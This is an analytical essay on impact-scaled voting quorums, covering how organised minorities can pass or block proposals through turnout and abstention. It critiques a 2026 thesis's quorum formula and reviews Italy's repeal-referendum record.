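# Voting thresholds that rise with the stakes, and what they do to organised minorities

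## How thresholds decide votes, and two ways a minority can win

A voting threshold is the amount of participation or support that a proposal needs to take effect. The simplest kind of vote has almost no threshold, because the side with more votes wins however few people take part. Many constitutions, trade unions and online organisations set higher thresholds, and some raise them when more is at stake. For instance, a club might accept a low turnout for a vote on its annual budget but require a high one to change its constitution.

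A voting threshold that rises with the stakes requires a way to measure them. This measure, called the *impact score*, may be a number, such as the amount of money a proposal would spend, or a legal category, such as "constitutional amendment". An *impact-scaled quorum* is a minimum level of turnout or support that rises with the score.

*What are the best quorum rules?* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2019) traces referendum quorums to worries that low turnout weakens a result's legitimacy, that voters may not resemble the wider public, and that minorities need protection on matters that call for broad consensus. Much of the worry is that small groups will get their way. But a threshold also favours the status quo, which stays in force when a proposal fails, and a small group may prefer the status quo.

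### Four thresholds and 1,000 voters

Take an electorate of 1,000 people.

A *participation quorum* is the minimum share of eligible voters who must vote, on either side, for a proposal to pass. An *approval quorum* is the minimum share who must vote yes. In an electorate of 1,000, a 30% participation quorum requires at least 300 people to vote, while a 30% approval quorum requires at least 300 to vote yes. Under both rules, the yes votes must also outnumber the no votes. According to Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues, participation quorums are typically half the electorate and approval quorums 25 to 40%, sometimes higher for questions about the constitution or sovereignty.

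A *supermajority* is a required share of the votes cast that is above one half. People who stay home are not counted, so 40 votes to 20 satisfies a two-thirds rule even in an electorate of 1,000. Krishna and Morgan (2012) note in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* that Florida and Illinois require a supermajority of voters for constitutional amendments.

A *double majority* requires both a majority of voters and a majority of member units, such as cantons or states. Suppose the 1,000 people live in one city of 550 and nine districts of 50. A proposal then needs more yes than no votes overall and must win in at least six of the ten places.

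### How a minority passes a proposal

Suppose there is no quorum. An organised group of 120 people supports a proposal and gets every member to the polls. 100 opponents vote against it, and the other 780 people stay home. The proposal passes by 120 to 100, with the support of 12% of the electorate.

Whether the result is a problem depends on what the 780 people who didn't vote wanted. If 500 of them dislike the proposal and 280 like it, a full vote would have defeated it by 600 to 400. The 120 are then a *passing minority*: a group of less than half the electorate that gets its proposal adopted against the wishes of most people. If the 780 lean the other way, or do not care, the low turnout did no harm. Turnout is the same in both cases, which limits what any quorum can do.

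A 30% participation quorum stops the 120, because only 220 people voted. But a vote of 151 to 149 would reach the quorum and pass, so when both sides turn out, a participation quorum guarantees only that supporters number slightly more than half the quorum. A two-thirds supermajority requirement also stops the 120, who have 54.5% of the vote, but it would not if only 60 opponents had voted, because it sets no minimum number of supporters.

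In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation of why the 120 would turn out when most of the 600 opponents do not. If the proposal takes $10 from each of 880 people and divides the money among the other 120, each winner gains about $73. The losers have just as much at stake in total, but each has little reason to spend an evening campaigning over $10, particularly as any loser would benefit from a successful campaign without having helped. A small group with concentrated benefits finds it easier to organise, and once organised it can reward members who take part and put pressure on those who do not.

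Economists have since built the cost of voting into formal models. In the usual version, a person votes only if the cost is less than the value of winning multiplied by the probability of casting a *pivotal vote*, one that changes the outcome. In a large electorate that probability is tiny, so only people with a strong interest in the result or a very low cost of voting take part. Campbell (1999), in *Large Electorates and Decisive Minorities*, examined one consequence, that the people who still vote may come mostly from the smaller camp. Taylor and Yildirim (2010), in *A unified analysis of rational voting with private values and group-specific costs*, found that as the electorate grows without limit, the outcome comes to depend entirely on the people with the lowest voting costs on each side. An organisation lowers those costs when it reminds its members to vote and drives them to the polls.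 In the same model, when the electorate is small, members of the minority vote at a higher rate, but the majority is still more likely to win.

A minority win may not always be bad. Krishna and Morgan consider a population in which 90% mildly favour one option, while the other 10% care more than nine times as much about defeating it. In a large election where voting is voluntary and takes time and effort, the 10% turn out at more than nine times the rate of the others and win. Krishna and Morgan count this in favour of majority rule, since the winning option has the greater total benefit. The later, published version, Krishna and Morgan (2015), ties this result to conditions on how values, the burden of voting and electorate sizes vary, and shows that other outcomes are possible without them. Even when the conditions hold, the argument does not cover a minority that wins because it is better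 organised rather than because it cares more.

In other models, the majority is less certain to win. *Assessment Voting in Large Electorates* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2017) describes a major strand of the literature in which both options are equally likely to win whatever the split of opinion, because supporters of the less popular option turn out at higher rates. *No Midcost Democracy* (Gersbach, Schichl and Tejada, 2025) adds a group of people who always vote. The majority's option wins both when voting is so costly that only this group votes and when the cost is so low that everyone does. At costs in between, there are equilibria in which each option is equally likely to win. The high-cost result assumes that the habitual voters are spread evenly across the two camps. Olson's argument gives a reason to doubt this, and if most habitual voters belong to the minority, the minority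 wins when voting is very costly.

People may also misjudge the race. *How a minority can win* (Landgren, Juul and Strogatz, 2021) simulates voters who look at their neighbours' preferences and stay home if victory or defeat seems certain. Minorities can win in this simulation too, especially where a neighbourhood is a poor guide to the whole electorate.

### How a minority blocks one

Now the same 1,000 voters have a 30% participation quorum and a more popular proposal, with 250 committed supporters and 100 committed opponents. The other 650 people will not vote. If both camps vote, turnout is 350 and the proposal passes by 250 to 100. If the 100 opponents stay home, turnout is 250, short of the required 300, and the proposal fails.

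The opponents are a *blocking minority*, a group of less than half the electorate that defeats a proposal more people support than oppose. They do this through *strategic abstention*, which means staying away so that the proposal fails for lack of turnout. Organised abstention of this kind is a boycott. Not all the opponents need to take part. If 51 of the 100 stay home, turnout is 299 and the proposal fails even if the other 49 vote no.

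The general condition is short. Let Y be the share of the electorate that would vote yes, Z the share that would vote no, and q the participation quorum. Abstention by the opponents turns a win for the proposal into a defeat exactly when

Z < Y < q ≤ Y + Z.

A boycott by the opponents changes the result when the proposal would pass if both camps voted (Z < Y and q ≤ Y + Z) but fails if only the supporters vote (Y < q). The example meets these conditions, with Z = 10%, Y = 25%, q = 30% and Y + Z = 35%. If Y reaches q, the supporters fill the quorum by themselves and a boycott achieves nothing. If Y + Z falls short of q, the proposal fails whether or not the opponents vote.

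A boycott can also backfire. Suppose 310 people would vote yes and 320 would vote no. The opponents would win by voting, but if they stay home, the 310 supporters meet the quorum and the proposal passes. Opponents therefore have to guess how many supporters will turn out, and equilibrium models of abstention describe that guess in detail.

Under a participation quorum, a single opponent can cause a proposal to pass by voting against it. Suppose the quorum is 300 and the count stands at 250 yes and 49 no. The proposal fails because turnout is one short, but one more no vote would meet the quorum and the proposal would pass by 250 to 50. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues show the same effect with nine voters and a quorum of four. With two votes for change and one for the status quo, change fails. A second vote for the status quo meets the quorum and ties the vote, which gives change an even chance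 of winning.

Kirneva and Nuñez (2023), in *Legitimacy of collective decisions*, point out that the majority's option wins when members must vote one after another in a roll call, because each can work out what those who follow will do. If there is a participation quorum and members are free to be absent, the minority can prevent that result by staying away, a tactic known in legislatures as "quorum-busting".

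### Why an approval quorum gives opponents no such lever

Under an approval quorum, only yes votes count towards the threshold. If a is the approval quorum, Y the yes votes and Z the no votes, the proposal passes when Y ≥ a and Y > Z. Opponents who stay home can only help the proposal, because they leave Y unchanged and make it easier for Y to exceed Z.

Under an approval quorum, opponents cannot change the result by staying away, but a popular proposal can still fail. If the quorum is 30%, the 250 supporters lose to the 100 opponents whatever the opponents do, because the proposal needs 300 votes in favour.

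A participation quorum works like an approval quorum of the same size when opponents coordinate on staying home. Well-informed opponents vote if there are at least as many of them as supporters, and stay home otherwise. The proposal can then pass only if Y > Z and Y ≥ q, which is the approval rule with q in place of a. A participation quorum of 50%, the typical level, therefore requires at least half of all eligible people to vote yes, which is more than most approval quorums require.

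The table applies the rules to the two examples and the boycott.

| Rule | 120 yes, 100 no | 250 yes, 100 no | 250 yes, opponents stay home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 30% participation quorum | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 20% approval quorum | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 30% approval quorum | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Two-thirds supermajority | Fails | Passes | Passes |

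A supermajority rule also lets a minority block a proposal, but its members have to come and vote. Under a two-thirds rule, it takes 126 no votes to defeat a proposal with 250 yes votes. The rule also gives opponents an extra reason to vote, because a no vote is about twice as likely as a yes vote to decide the outcome. If there are already nine no votes, a tenth defeats the proposal when there are 18 or 19 yes votes. If there are already ten no votes, one more yes vote passes the proposal only when there are exactly 19 yes votes so far. In Krishna and Morgan's draft, this effect on turnout comes on top of the two-to-one rule itself, so in large elections a two-thirds rule gives opponents' interests four times the weight of supporters'.

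Under a double majority, the outcome depends on where the opponents live. In the electorate with one city and nine districts, if 26 people vote no in each of five districts, the proposal carries only five of the ten places, and 130 people defeat 870.

### Why a weightier decision might need a higher threshold

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the standard argument in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which side of future votes they will be on. The person faces two costs. The first, which they call an external cost, is the harm the group may do to the person by outvoting them. It falls as the rule requires more people to agree, and reaches zero at unanimity. The second is the cost of reaching agreement, which rises with the number required and climbs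 steeply near unanimity, where each holdout can demand a lot in exchange for consent. If this were the only cost, dictatorship would be the most efficient rule, as they observe in *The Costs of Decision-Making*.

The best voting rule for a person requires k people to agree, where k minimises C(k) + D(k). C(k) is the person's expected cost of being outvoted under that rule, and D(k) is the cost of getting k people to agree. Half the group plus one has no special status in this calculation. For decisions that can do severe damage, such as taking away property rights, C stays high until k is close to the whole group, so the best k is larger. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of zoning, where changing the permitted use of one plot may need near-consensus among the neighbouring owners.

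High stakes raise the best threshold only if they increase the harm from being outvoted proportionally more than the burden of reaching agreement. If both double, the threshold that minimises their total stays the same. Buchanan and Tullock also allow for harms that continue when the group fails to act. Too high a threshold leaves everyone with these harms. They exclude from their argument societies with permanent, predictable coalitions, whose members already know which side they will be on.

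The number k is how many people in the whole group must agree, so its closest match among the four thresholds is an approval quorum. Nothing in the argument justifies counting opponents towards the total. Yet many people who call for a higher bar want higher turnout. After Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, a widely circulated petition for a second referendum demanded a supermajority and a 75% participation quorum. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues observe that under such rules the simple majority for Leave in the first vote might count as provisional at most.

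With 250 supporters and 100 opponents, a proposal can meet a 20% participation quorum on its supporters' votes alone, so a boycott can't block it. At 30%, the opponents can block it by not voting. At 40%, it fails even if all 350 people vote. A formula that raises the quorum with the impact score can produce all three results for the same proposal with the same support.

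## A 2026 formula for a quorum that rises with impact

*Programmable Participatory Governance* (Montenegro, 2026) proposes a participation quorum that rises linearly with a proposal's impact score. The quorum is part of a design for online citizen voting in which each proposal goes through public deliberation, a constitutional check, a vote, and then a period when citizens can veto it. Montenegro wants the system to resist manipulation by coordinated minorities, and offers a theorem and a simulation as evidence that it would.

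The quorum for proposal i is

Q(i) = Q_base + α·σ(i).

Q_base is the quorum for the least important proposals, σ(i) is the impact score, from 0 to 1, and α is the most that the score can add. Q_base + α cannot exceed 1, since no more than the whole electorate can vote. Montenegro gives 0.20 as an example baseline. With that baseline and an α of 0.4, quorums range from 20% for the least important proposals to 60% for the most important.

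The score is a weighted combination of three estimates: how much money the proposal involves relative to the budget, what share of the eligible population it affects, and how easily a later decision could reverse it (low, medium or high). Each becomes a number between 0 and 1. Montenegro lets voters set the weights through the same process as everything else. Suppose a project would use 80% of the budget, affect 60% of the population and be very hard to undo, which counts as 1. With equal weights, its score is 0.8 and its quorum is 52%.

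A proposal passes if turnout is at least Q(i) and more than half of the votes cast are in favour. Blank ballots count towards turnout. Montenegro's formulas use a single total for votes cast, which includes blank ballots, so they also make it harder to get past half. If 290 people vote yes, 270 vote no and 25 cast blank ballots, the proposal fails because 290 is less than half of 585. Without the blank ballots, it would have had a majority.

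Montenegro says the formula generalises Switzerland's practice of requiring a double majority only for constitutional changes, but a double majority sets no minimum turnout.

### The deterrence theorem

The theorem compares what a faction gains by manipulating a vote with what it spends on mobilising its members. If the faction controls a share f of the electorate, its gain is

G(f,Q) = g_max · (1 − e^(−k·max(f − Q, 0)))

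and its cost is

C(f) = c₁f² + c₂f.

The gain is zero until the faction is larger than the quorum, then climbs quickly and levels off towards g_max. The cost rises more and more steeply, on the assumption that each extra recruit is harder to mobilise than the last. Montenegro sets g_max at 0.80, k at 6.0, c₁ at 0.55 and c₂ at 0.08, and acknowledges that these values are representative and not based on data about real mobilisation.

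According to the theorem, for any quorum above zero there is a critical faction size f*, and every smaller faction spends more than it gains. With a quorum of 0.2, f* is about 0.209. A faction of 0.15 then spends 0.024 and gains nothing, while a faction of 0.25 spends 0.054 and gains 0.207, almost four times as much. The critical size rises to about 0.318 for a quorum of 0.3 and about 0.431 for a quorum of 0.4.

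The critical size is barely above the quorum each time, almost entirely because of the formula for the gain. A faction smaller than the quorum gains nothing, so any positive cost deters it. The small gap above the quorum depends on the gain rising gradually with the size of the faction. But a proposal that passes by one vote usually takes effect in full. If the gain jumped straight to 0.80 once the faction outgrew the quorum, f* would equal Q.

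The proof also contains a small error. Montenegro defines f* as the largest faction size at which the cost is at least as high as the gain, but the cost and gain curves can cross twice. If g_max were 0.3 and the quorum 0.2, a faction of 0.4 would gain 0.21 at a cost of 0.12, while mobilising the entire electorate would cost 0.63, more than the maximum possible gain. f* would then be 1, and the theorem would wrongly imply that the faction of 0.4 is deterred. Defining f* as the first crossing fixes this.

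The rise of f* with Q is an argument for high quorums, though Montenegro calls it a key argument for dynamic rather than fixed ones. A fixed quorum of 60% would deter factions at least as well on every proposal as one that ranges from 20% to 60%. The reason to vary the quorum is that minor proposals would rarely pass at 60%, as Montenegro also points out.

### What a faction needs when everyone's votes count

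Under the passing condition, a faction doesn't have to fill the quorum by itself, because votes against the proposal count towards it too. A proposal with an impact score of 0.9 has a quorum of 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 56%. If 29% of the electorate vote yes and 27% vote no, turnout is 56% and the proposal passes, with its opponents supplying almost half of the quorum. Yet at Q = 0.56 the theorem's critical size is about 0.628, which means that no minority should find manipulation worthwhile. In the model's own units, the cost of mobilising 29% of the electorate is only 0.069.

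How large a faction must be to win depends on how many opponents vote. If 10% of the electorate vote no, supporters need 46% to reach the 56% quorum. If 20% vote no, they need 36%. The smallest share that can win is just above 28%, half the quorum. If more than 28% vote no, supporters need a larger share because they must still outnumber their opponents.

Montenegro acknowledges that a faction needs only a majority of those who vote, and leaves modelling faction size and turnout together to future work. But the thesis calls this simplification conservative, when it makes the rule look safer than it is. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026), a study of blockchain organisations in which members can assign their voting power to delegates, treats the quorum and the majority requirement separately. Its main measure is based on how many of the largest delegates are needed to reach the quorum. In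 some organisations one is enough, but the study notes that this delegate may still be unable to pass a proposal alone, since a majority requirement may also apply.

The veto does little to stop a minority that can pass a proposal. Montenegro lets citizens send an approved decision back if enough of them object within a set period, but the required share of the whole electorate is typically higher than the original quorum. In the example, then, 29% of the electorate can pass the proposal, but more than 56% would have to object to send it back. Montenegro sets this threshold high to stop minorities from reversing majority decisions. It also rises with impact, which makes higher-impact decisions harder to reverse.

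### The same boycott at two impact scores

The theorem covers only attempts to pass a proposal, not attempts to block one. The formula makes blocking easier as the stakes rise.

Suppose 45% of the electorate support a proposal, 15% oppose it and 40% will not vote. At an impact score of 0.9, the quorum is 56%. If both supporters and opponents vote, turnout is 60% and the proposal passes by three to one. If the opponents stay home, turnout is 45% and the proposal fails. At a score of 0.1, the quorum is 24%, so the supporters meet it on their own and the opponents cannot block the proposal by staying home.

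The abstention condition gives the range of scores at which a boycott works. The quorum has to be above 45% and no higher than 60%, so the score has to be above

(0.45 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.625

and can be as high as (0.60 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 1. For this proposal, every score above 0.625 gives the 15% a way to defeat the 45%.

At a score of 0.9, in an electorate of 1,000, only 41 of the 150 opponents need to stay home to defeat the proposal. Supporters can best respond by recruiting voters from the 400 people who had planned to stay home, but this is harder when opponents are trying to keep the campaign quiet. The Congress of Local and Regional Authorities' *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022), drawn up by the Council of Europe's Venice Commission, warns that turnout is likely to fall further when opponents stay out of the campaign. The Commission also sees a strong temptation to falsify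 turnout figures when opposition is weak.

Montenegro's design includes one remedy for boycotts, though the thesis does not present it as such. An optional module would require every citizen to register participation in each vote, with the option of a blank ballot. If nearly everyone complied, as in Australia, where compulsory voting has kept turnout above 90%, a boycott would be impossible and the quorum would be redundant, because every vote would meet it.

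### An approval quorum in place of turnout

An approval quorum could rise with the impact score in the same way, and it would remove the reason to boycott. Choosing the level is the hard part. The table applies four rules to a proposal with an impact score of 0.9.

| Rule at σ = 0.9 | 45% yes, 15% no | 45% yes, opponents stay home | 29% yes, 27% no | 30% yes, 5% no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% participation quorum | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
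| 56% approval quorum | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 35% approval quorum | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 28% approval quorum | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

If the formula kept Montenegro's numbers but counted only yes votes, a proposal would need support from 56% of the electorate, so the one with 45% support would fail whatever its opponents did. Halving the numbers lowers the requirement to 28%. This passes every proposal that the participation quorum passes, because a majority at 56% turnout is more than 28% of the electorate. It also passes proposals with little opposition whose turnout is too low for the original rule. An approval quorum of 35% stops the faction of 29% and protects the proposal with 45% support from a boycott, but it also defeats a proposal that voters support six to one.

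That last result is the drawback of an approval quorum. According to the Congress of Local and Regional Authorities text, an approval quorum can make change excessively difficult, and a majority that wins clearly but still falls short will feel cheated. In the guidelines of the *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums*, the Venice Commission advises against both turnout and approval quorums, but accepts an approval quorum or a special majority for matters of fundamental constitutional significance. This exception, which does not extend to turnout quorums, is a simple two-level form of scaling by impact.

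### Whether higher stakes call for more turnout

Montenegro also argues that a decision is less likely to reflect what the population wants when few people vote on it, so important decisions should require more votes.

*Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova, 2026) treats a similar idea as a problem in statistics. A planner watches votes arrive before a deadline and wants to carry out whatever most of the electorate prefers. A correct decision earns a reward R, and each period of waiting reduces the payoff by κ. The best policy is to decide as soon as one side's lead reaches a threshold, which depends on the number of votes cast and the time left. Raising R relative to κ never lowers the threshold, so higher stakes justify a more demanding rule.

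The threshold applies to the lead, however, and it grows slowly. For large electorates and high stakes, Bhatt and colleagues derive an approximate rule, which is to stop when

(d/s)² / (1/s − 1/ŝ) ≥ 2 log ρ − 2 log log ρ,

where d is the lead, s the number of votes so far, ŝ the expected final number and ρ the ratio R/κ. Suppose 300 votes are in and the planner expects 600. If ρ is 1,000, the required lead is about 39 votes. If ρ is 100,000, it is about 52. Making the decision a hundred times weightier raises the required lead by about a third. At the deadline the requirement disappears and the side in front wins.

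In this model, a large lead can make up for low turnout, which is impossible under Montenegro's formula. With 1,000 voters and a 56% quorum, his formula rejects a proposal that wins 450 to 0 and passes one that wins 290 to 270, although the first result is much better evidence that most people prefer the proposal. However, Bhatt and colleagues take the arrival of votes as given and treat the people who have voted as a fair sample of those who haven't. A boycott breaks that assumption, because the count overstates support when opponents stay home on purpose. Still, staying home would not help opponents under a rule based on the lead, since it only widens the gap.

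### A faction that loses in every round

The theorem covers a single vote. Montenegro adds a proposition about a faction smaller than f* that keeps trying over many rounds. The faction weights the next round's payoff, relative to the present one, by a discount factor β between 0 and 1. According to the proposition, the faction can gain in the long run if β is above a critical value, which rises with both Q_base and α. On this view, a steeper formula also protects against slow capture, because only very patient factions would persist.

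But the model contains no source for this gain. By the definition of f*, a faction smaller than f* loses in every round. Although the proof refers to a later payoff, once the faction's position is established, the model defines the long-run payoff as only the discounted sum of the single-round payoffs. With a quorum of 0.2, a faction of 0.15 that mobilises every time loses 0.024 per round. Over an endless series of rounds, its discounted loss is 0.24 if β is 0.9 and 2.4 if β is 0.99. A more patient faction, with a higher β, therefore loses more, and no value of β makes the sum positive.

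Montenegro relies on the folk theorem, a game theory result about which outcomes patient players can sustain in a repeated game. The theorem applies to outcomes that give each player more than they could secure alone. This faction can secure zero by not mobilising, so the theorem does not show that it would accept a string of losses. The proof also requires the gain to fall strictly as the quorum rises, but below the quorum the gain is already zero and cannot fall.

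An organised minority might still profit over time in ways that the model leaves out. Most simply, a faction of 25% can win on minor proposals, where the quorum is 20%, and save its effort on major ones, though this takes no patience. Changing the rules is more worrying, because Montenegro's design lets voters change Q_base, α and the weights through the ordinary process. A proposal to cut α from 0.4 to 0.1, for example, costs no money and is easy to reverse, but affects everyone. With equal weights, its impact score is one third and its quorum is 33%. Once it passes, no later proposal faces a quorum above 30%. A group that could never get turnout to 56% might reach 33% once, and that would be worth several rounds of losses. Giving every change to the voting rules an impact score of 1 would prevent this.

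Montenegro suggests that patient colluders would be detectable because they have to keep up their strategy over many rounds. But the system is meant to store no individual participation records, so an observer would see the totals but not who took part in each round.

### What the simulation can show

Montenegro's simulation runs for 100 rounds with three kinds of agent. At the start, passive agents take part in about 14% of votes, active agents in 34% and strategic agents in 52%, with random variation around each rate. The runs use baseline quorums of 20%, 30% and 40%. Montenegro reports that approval rates settle above one half and that the veto does not destabilise the system. In runs with higher quorums, average participation is higher but fewer proposals pass.

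The agents do not interact, remember earlier rounds or change their behaviour in response to results. A strategic agent is therefore just one that votes often. It cannot work out that a proposal is short of the quorum and decline to vote so that it fails, so the simulation does not test boycotts. Because the agents cannot respond to a quorum, the rise in participation must come from how Montenegro set the rates or averaged the votes, and it isn't evidence that higher quorums increase turnout.

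The simulation can show how often a given level of turnout meets a given quorum. If the three kinds of agent are equally common, average turnout at the starting rates is about 33%, enough for a quorum of 30% but usually not for one of 40%. An electorate of only strategic agents would average 52%, short of the 56% in the example. Montenegro's list of parameters contains no value for α and no impact scores, so it is hard to tell whether the runs tested a rising quorum or only three fixed ones.

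Montenegro acknowledges in the chapter on limitations that the simulation shows only that the system behaves well under some settings, not that any real community matches them. The participation rates draw on cross-national research, and Montenegro wants to replace them with rates measured in pilot projects in cooperatives and municipalities.

### Changing the numbers that set the quorum

A faction can also manipulate the figures used to calculate the quorum, such as the size of the electorate. If a register of 1,000 people includes 100 who have moved away, a 56% quorum requires 62% of the remaining 900 to vote. Fake accounts make the quorum easier to reach when their owner votes with them, since each one adds to turnout and to the yes votes. Montenegro proposes combining cryptographic proofs with vouching by other members to keep the register accurate, and describes the identity problem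 as only partly solved.

The impact score leaves more room for manipulation, because smaller projects score lower and sponsors therefore have a reason to divide a large one. The project with a quorum of 52% uses 80% of the budget, affects 60% of the population and is very hard to undo. Suppose its sponsors split it into four equal parts, each of which uses 20% of the budget, affects a different 15% of the population and is just as hard to undo. Each part scores 0.45 and has a quorum of 38%. If 21% of the electorate vote yes and 19% vote no, the turnout of 40% is enough for every part to pass, but the whole project would have failed. If officials also decide that the smaller parts are easier to reverse, and rate them at 0.5 on that input, the quorum for each part falls to 31%.

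Splitting a proposal has drawbacks for its sponsors, who now have to win four votes and whose opponents are warned by the first. These drawbacks are much smaller if the first vote effectively settles the others, as when a town has already paid for half a bridge. Swiss courts have dealt with this in cantons where large public spending can go to a popular vote. In a ruling reproduced in Omnilex's *financial referendum and project changes in road construction*, the Federal Supreme Court allowed authorities to divide a large building project if the division does not change who has the power to decide and each part makes sense by itself, so that voters remain free to reject the later stages.

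Environmental law has a longer record of the same problem, since many projects need an impact assessment only above a certain size. Enríquez de Salamanca, in *Project splitting in environmental impact assessment*, focuses on Spain and finds that splitting is much more common than people generally accept, and that developers do it in several ways and for various reasons. An EU directive required an assessment for high-voltage power lines longer than 15 km, and the European Court of Justice held that this covered a line crossing a border even if less than 15 km lay in the country concerned. According to InforMEA's summary, the court added that developers cannot avoid the directive by splitting a project. But in 2022 the same court allowed more room for splitting in oil and gas exploration. According to Stangl, in *‘Salami Slicing’ of Exploration Projects is not contrary to the Hydrocarbons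 Directive*, it found that dividing a project to fit national size limits does not in itself break the Hydrocarbons Directive, which gives member states considerable discretion.

The obvious defence is to add related proposals together and score the total. In the example, all four parts would then face the 52% quorum. But somebody has to decide which proposals are related, and a sponsor can space them out over several years or put them forward under different names.

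Opponents have the reverse incentive. The earlier proposal, with 45% in favour and 15% against, might score 0.4 for money, 0.5 for people affected and 0.5 for reversibility. Its impact score would be 0.47 and its quorum 38.7%, which the supporters can fill alone. If the opponents persuade the assessors that the proposal would be very hard to undo, its reversibility score rises to 1. That raises the impact score to 0.63 and the quorum to 45.3%, just above what the supporters can reach. Nearly all of the opponents would have to stay home for the boycott to work, but they could then block a proposal that has three times as many supporters as opponents. If they can also push up the estimates for money and people affected, fewer of them need to stay home.

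Montenegro places the scoring in the validation stage, between deliberation and the vote, and suggests that software could do part of that stage's work. The proposer supplies the first estimates of cost and scope. The thesis's full list of steps that a proposal can go through includes no step for challenging a score. Montenegro warns that well-funded groups could pack the expert panels that advise on proposals. Those panels would be a natural place to argue over a project's cost, its reach or how hard it would be to undo.

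## Italy's fixed turnout quorum and the boycott

Italy has used a fixed quorum for more than fifty years in referendums that repeal laws, so nobody has to score a proposal's impact. According to Article 75 in Legislationline's *Constitution of the Italian Republic* (1947), 500,000 voters or five regional councils can call a vote on repealing all or part of a law. The repeal takes effect if a majority of eligible voters take part and a majority of the valid votes favour it. The quorum is therefore just over 50% turnout, whether the vote concerns shop opening hours or nuclear power. The constitution excludes some weighty subjects from these referendums altogether, namely tax and budget laws, amnesties and pardons, and laws that ratify treaties.

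International IDEA's *Are referendum results binding?* quotes Article 138, which governs constitutional amendments, as requiring only a majority of valid votes, at any turnout. In 2001 an amendment that gave more power to the regions passed with yes votes from 21% of the electorate. In 1999 a proposal to change the rules for electing the Chamber of Deputies had failed with yes votes from 43% of the electorate.

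The turnout rule therefore does not follow the stakes, though it has some logic. A constitutional amendment goes to the voters only if both chambers of Parliament have approved it twice but it fell short of two thirds in the final round. In a repeal referendum, voters overturn a law that Parliament has passed, and the quorum protects that law whatever its subject.

### The record since 1974

The Interior Ministry's record of results, *Referendum popolari* (Dipartimento per gli Affari interni e territoriali), lists 67 repeal questions up to 2016. Of the 38 put to voters by 1995, 35 met the quorum, but only four of the next 29 did. All ten questions in 2022 and 2025 also fell short. Only one of the last ten rounds of voting has produced a valid result (Giorgilli, *E pur si muove*, 2026).

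The table lists some of the main votes. The fourth column matters most for a boycott because it shows how much of the quorum supporters filled by themselves.

| Repeal question | Turnout | Yes, share of valid votes | Yes, share of electorate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce law, 1974 | 87.7% | 40.7% | 35.0% | Rejected |
| Hunting rules, 1990 | 43.4% | 92.2% | 37.7% | No quorum |
| Preference votes, 1991 | 62.5% | 95.6% | 56.8% | Passed |
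| Drug law, 1993 | 77.0% | 55.4% | 40.2% | Passed |
| Election law, 1999 | 49.6% | 91.5% | 42.9% | No quorum |
| Assisted reproduction, 2005 (four questions) | 25.6–25.7% | 77.4–88.8% | 18.9–21.8% | No quorum |
| Water, nuclear power and ministers' trials, 2011 (four questions) | 54.8% | 94.1–95.8% | 50.9–51.8% | Passed |
| Offshore drilling, 2016 | 32.2% | 86.4% | 27.4% | No quorum |
| Employment law, 2025 (four questions) | 29.9% | 85.8–87.6% | about 25–26% | No quorum |
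| Citizenship, 2025 | 29.9% | 65.3% | about 19% | No quorum |

On all nine repeal questions between 1974 and 1985, turnout was above 77% and most voters opposed repeal. Opponents could also have defeated all nine by staying home, since the yes votes never came close to half the electorate. Since 1997, no proposal has met the quorum and lost. Four passed, all in 2011, and 35 failed for lack of turnout, although yes votes outnumbered no votes on 34 of them.

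### Campaigns for staying home

Italian politicians have often openly urged voters to abstain. In 1991 the Socialist leader Bettino Craxi and Umberto Bossi of the Northern League called for a boycott of the referendum on preference votes. The boycott failed because yes voters alone made up almost 57% of the electorate. Four days before the 2005 votes on assisted reproduction, Pope Benedict XVI asked what the principle of wisdom was, if not to abstain from all that is odious to God. Turnout was under 26%. In 2016 Prime Minister Matteo Renzi urged people to skip the vote on offshore drilling, arguing that ending drilling rights would make Italy more dependent on imported energy. In June 2025 many politicians in the governing majority advised citizens not to vote on employment law and citizenship, while the main opposition parties campaigned for turnout.

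The 1993 vote on the drug law shows what a boycott can do, because both sides turned out and the ministry counted them. Yes votes came from 40.2% of the electorate and no votes from 32.4%. With q at 50%, the figures satisfy the abstention condition from the first section:

32.4% < 40.2% < 50% ≤ 72.6%.

Another 4.4% of the electorate cast blank or spoiled ballots, which count towards turnout. If every opponent had refused the ballot paper, turnout would have been 44.6% and the proposal would have failed.

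The boycott would have been hard to carry out, because total turnout was so high that about 12.9 million of the 15.5 million no voters, or 83%, would have had to stay away. A boycott needs fewer opponents when other people take less interest in the referendum. It would have been much easier two years later, in 1995, when turnout was about 57%. Five of the twelve questions passed that year, and opponents could have reversed each result by keeping between 32 and 42% of their own voters at home.

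By 1999 turnout had fallen to around the quorum. That year's election-law proposal received 21.2 million yes votes and 2.0 million no votes, but it failed because turnout was 207,010 voters short of the quorum. It would have passed if that many more people had voted, even if all of them had voted no.

### Boycott or apathy

Official totals don't distinguish people who boycott a referendum from people who forget about it, but they can show when a boycott could not have changed the result. Under the abstention condition, opponents can change a result by staying home only if there are fewer of them than supporters (Z < Y) but enough to complete the quorum (Y + Z ≥ q). Both can be true only if Y is more than half of q. Under Italy's rule, supporters must therefore number more than about a quarter of the electorate, or slightly less if many people cast blank ballots. Below that level, any group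 of opponents large enough to complete the quorum would also have been large enough to win the vote.

Of the 35 questions that have failed since 1997, 28 had so few yes votes that they would have failed, either on turnout or on the count, even if every opponent had voted. These include the 2005 questions, despite the Church's boycott campaign, and the 2025 citizenship question.

The other seven are the 1999 question, its repeat in 2000, the 2016 drilling question and the four employment questions of 2025. In 1999, abstention by opponents decided the outcome if opponents made up between 1% and 77% of the people who stayed home, which they almost certainly did. In 2016 the range was much narrower, from 26% to 34%. The range was narrower still for the 2000 repeat and the employment questions, because only about a quarter of the electorate voted yes.

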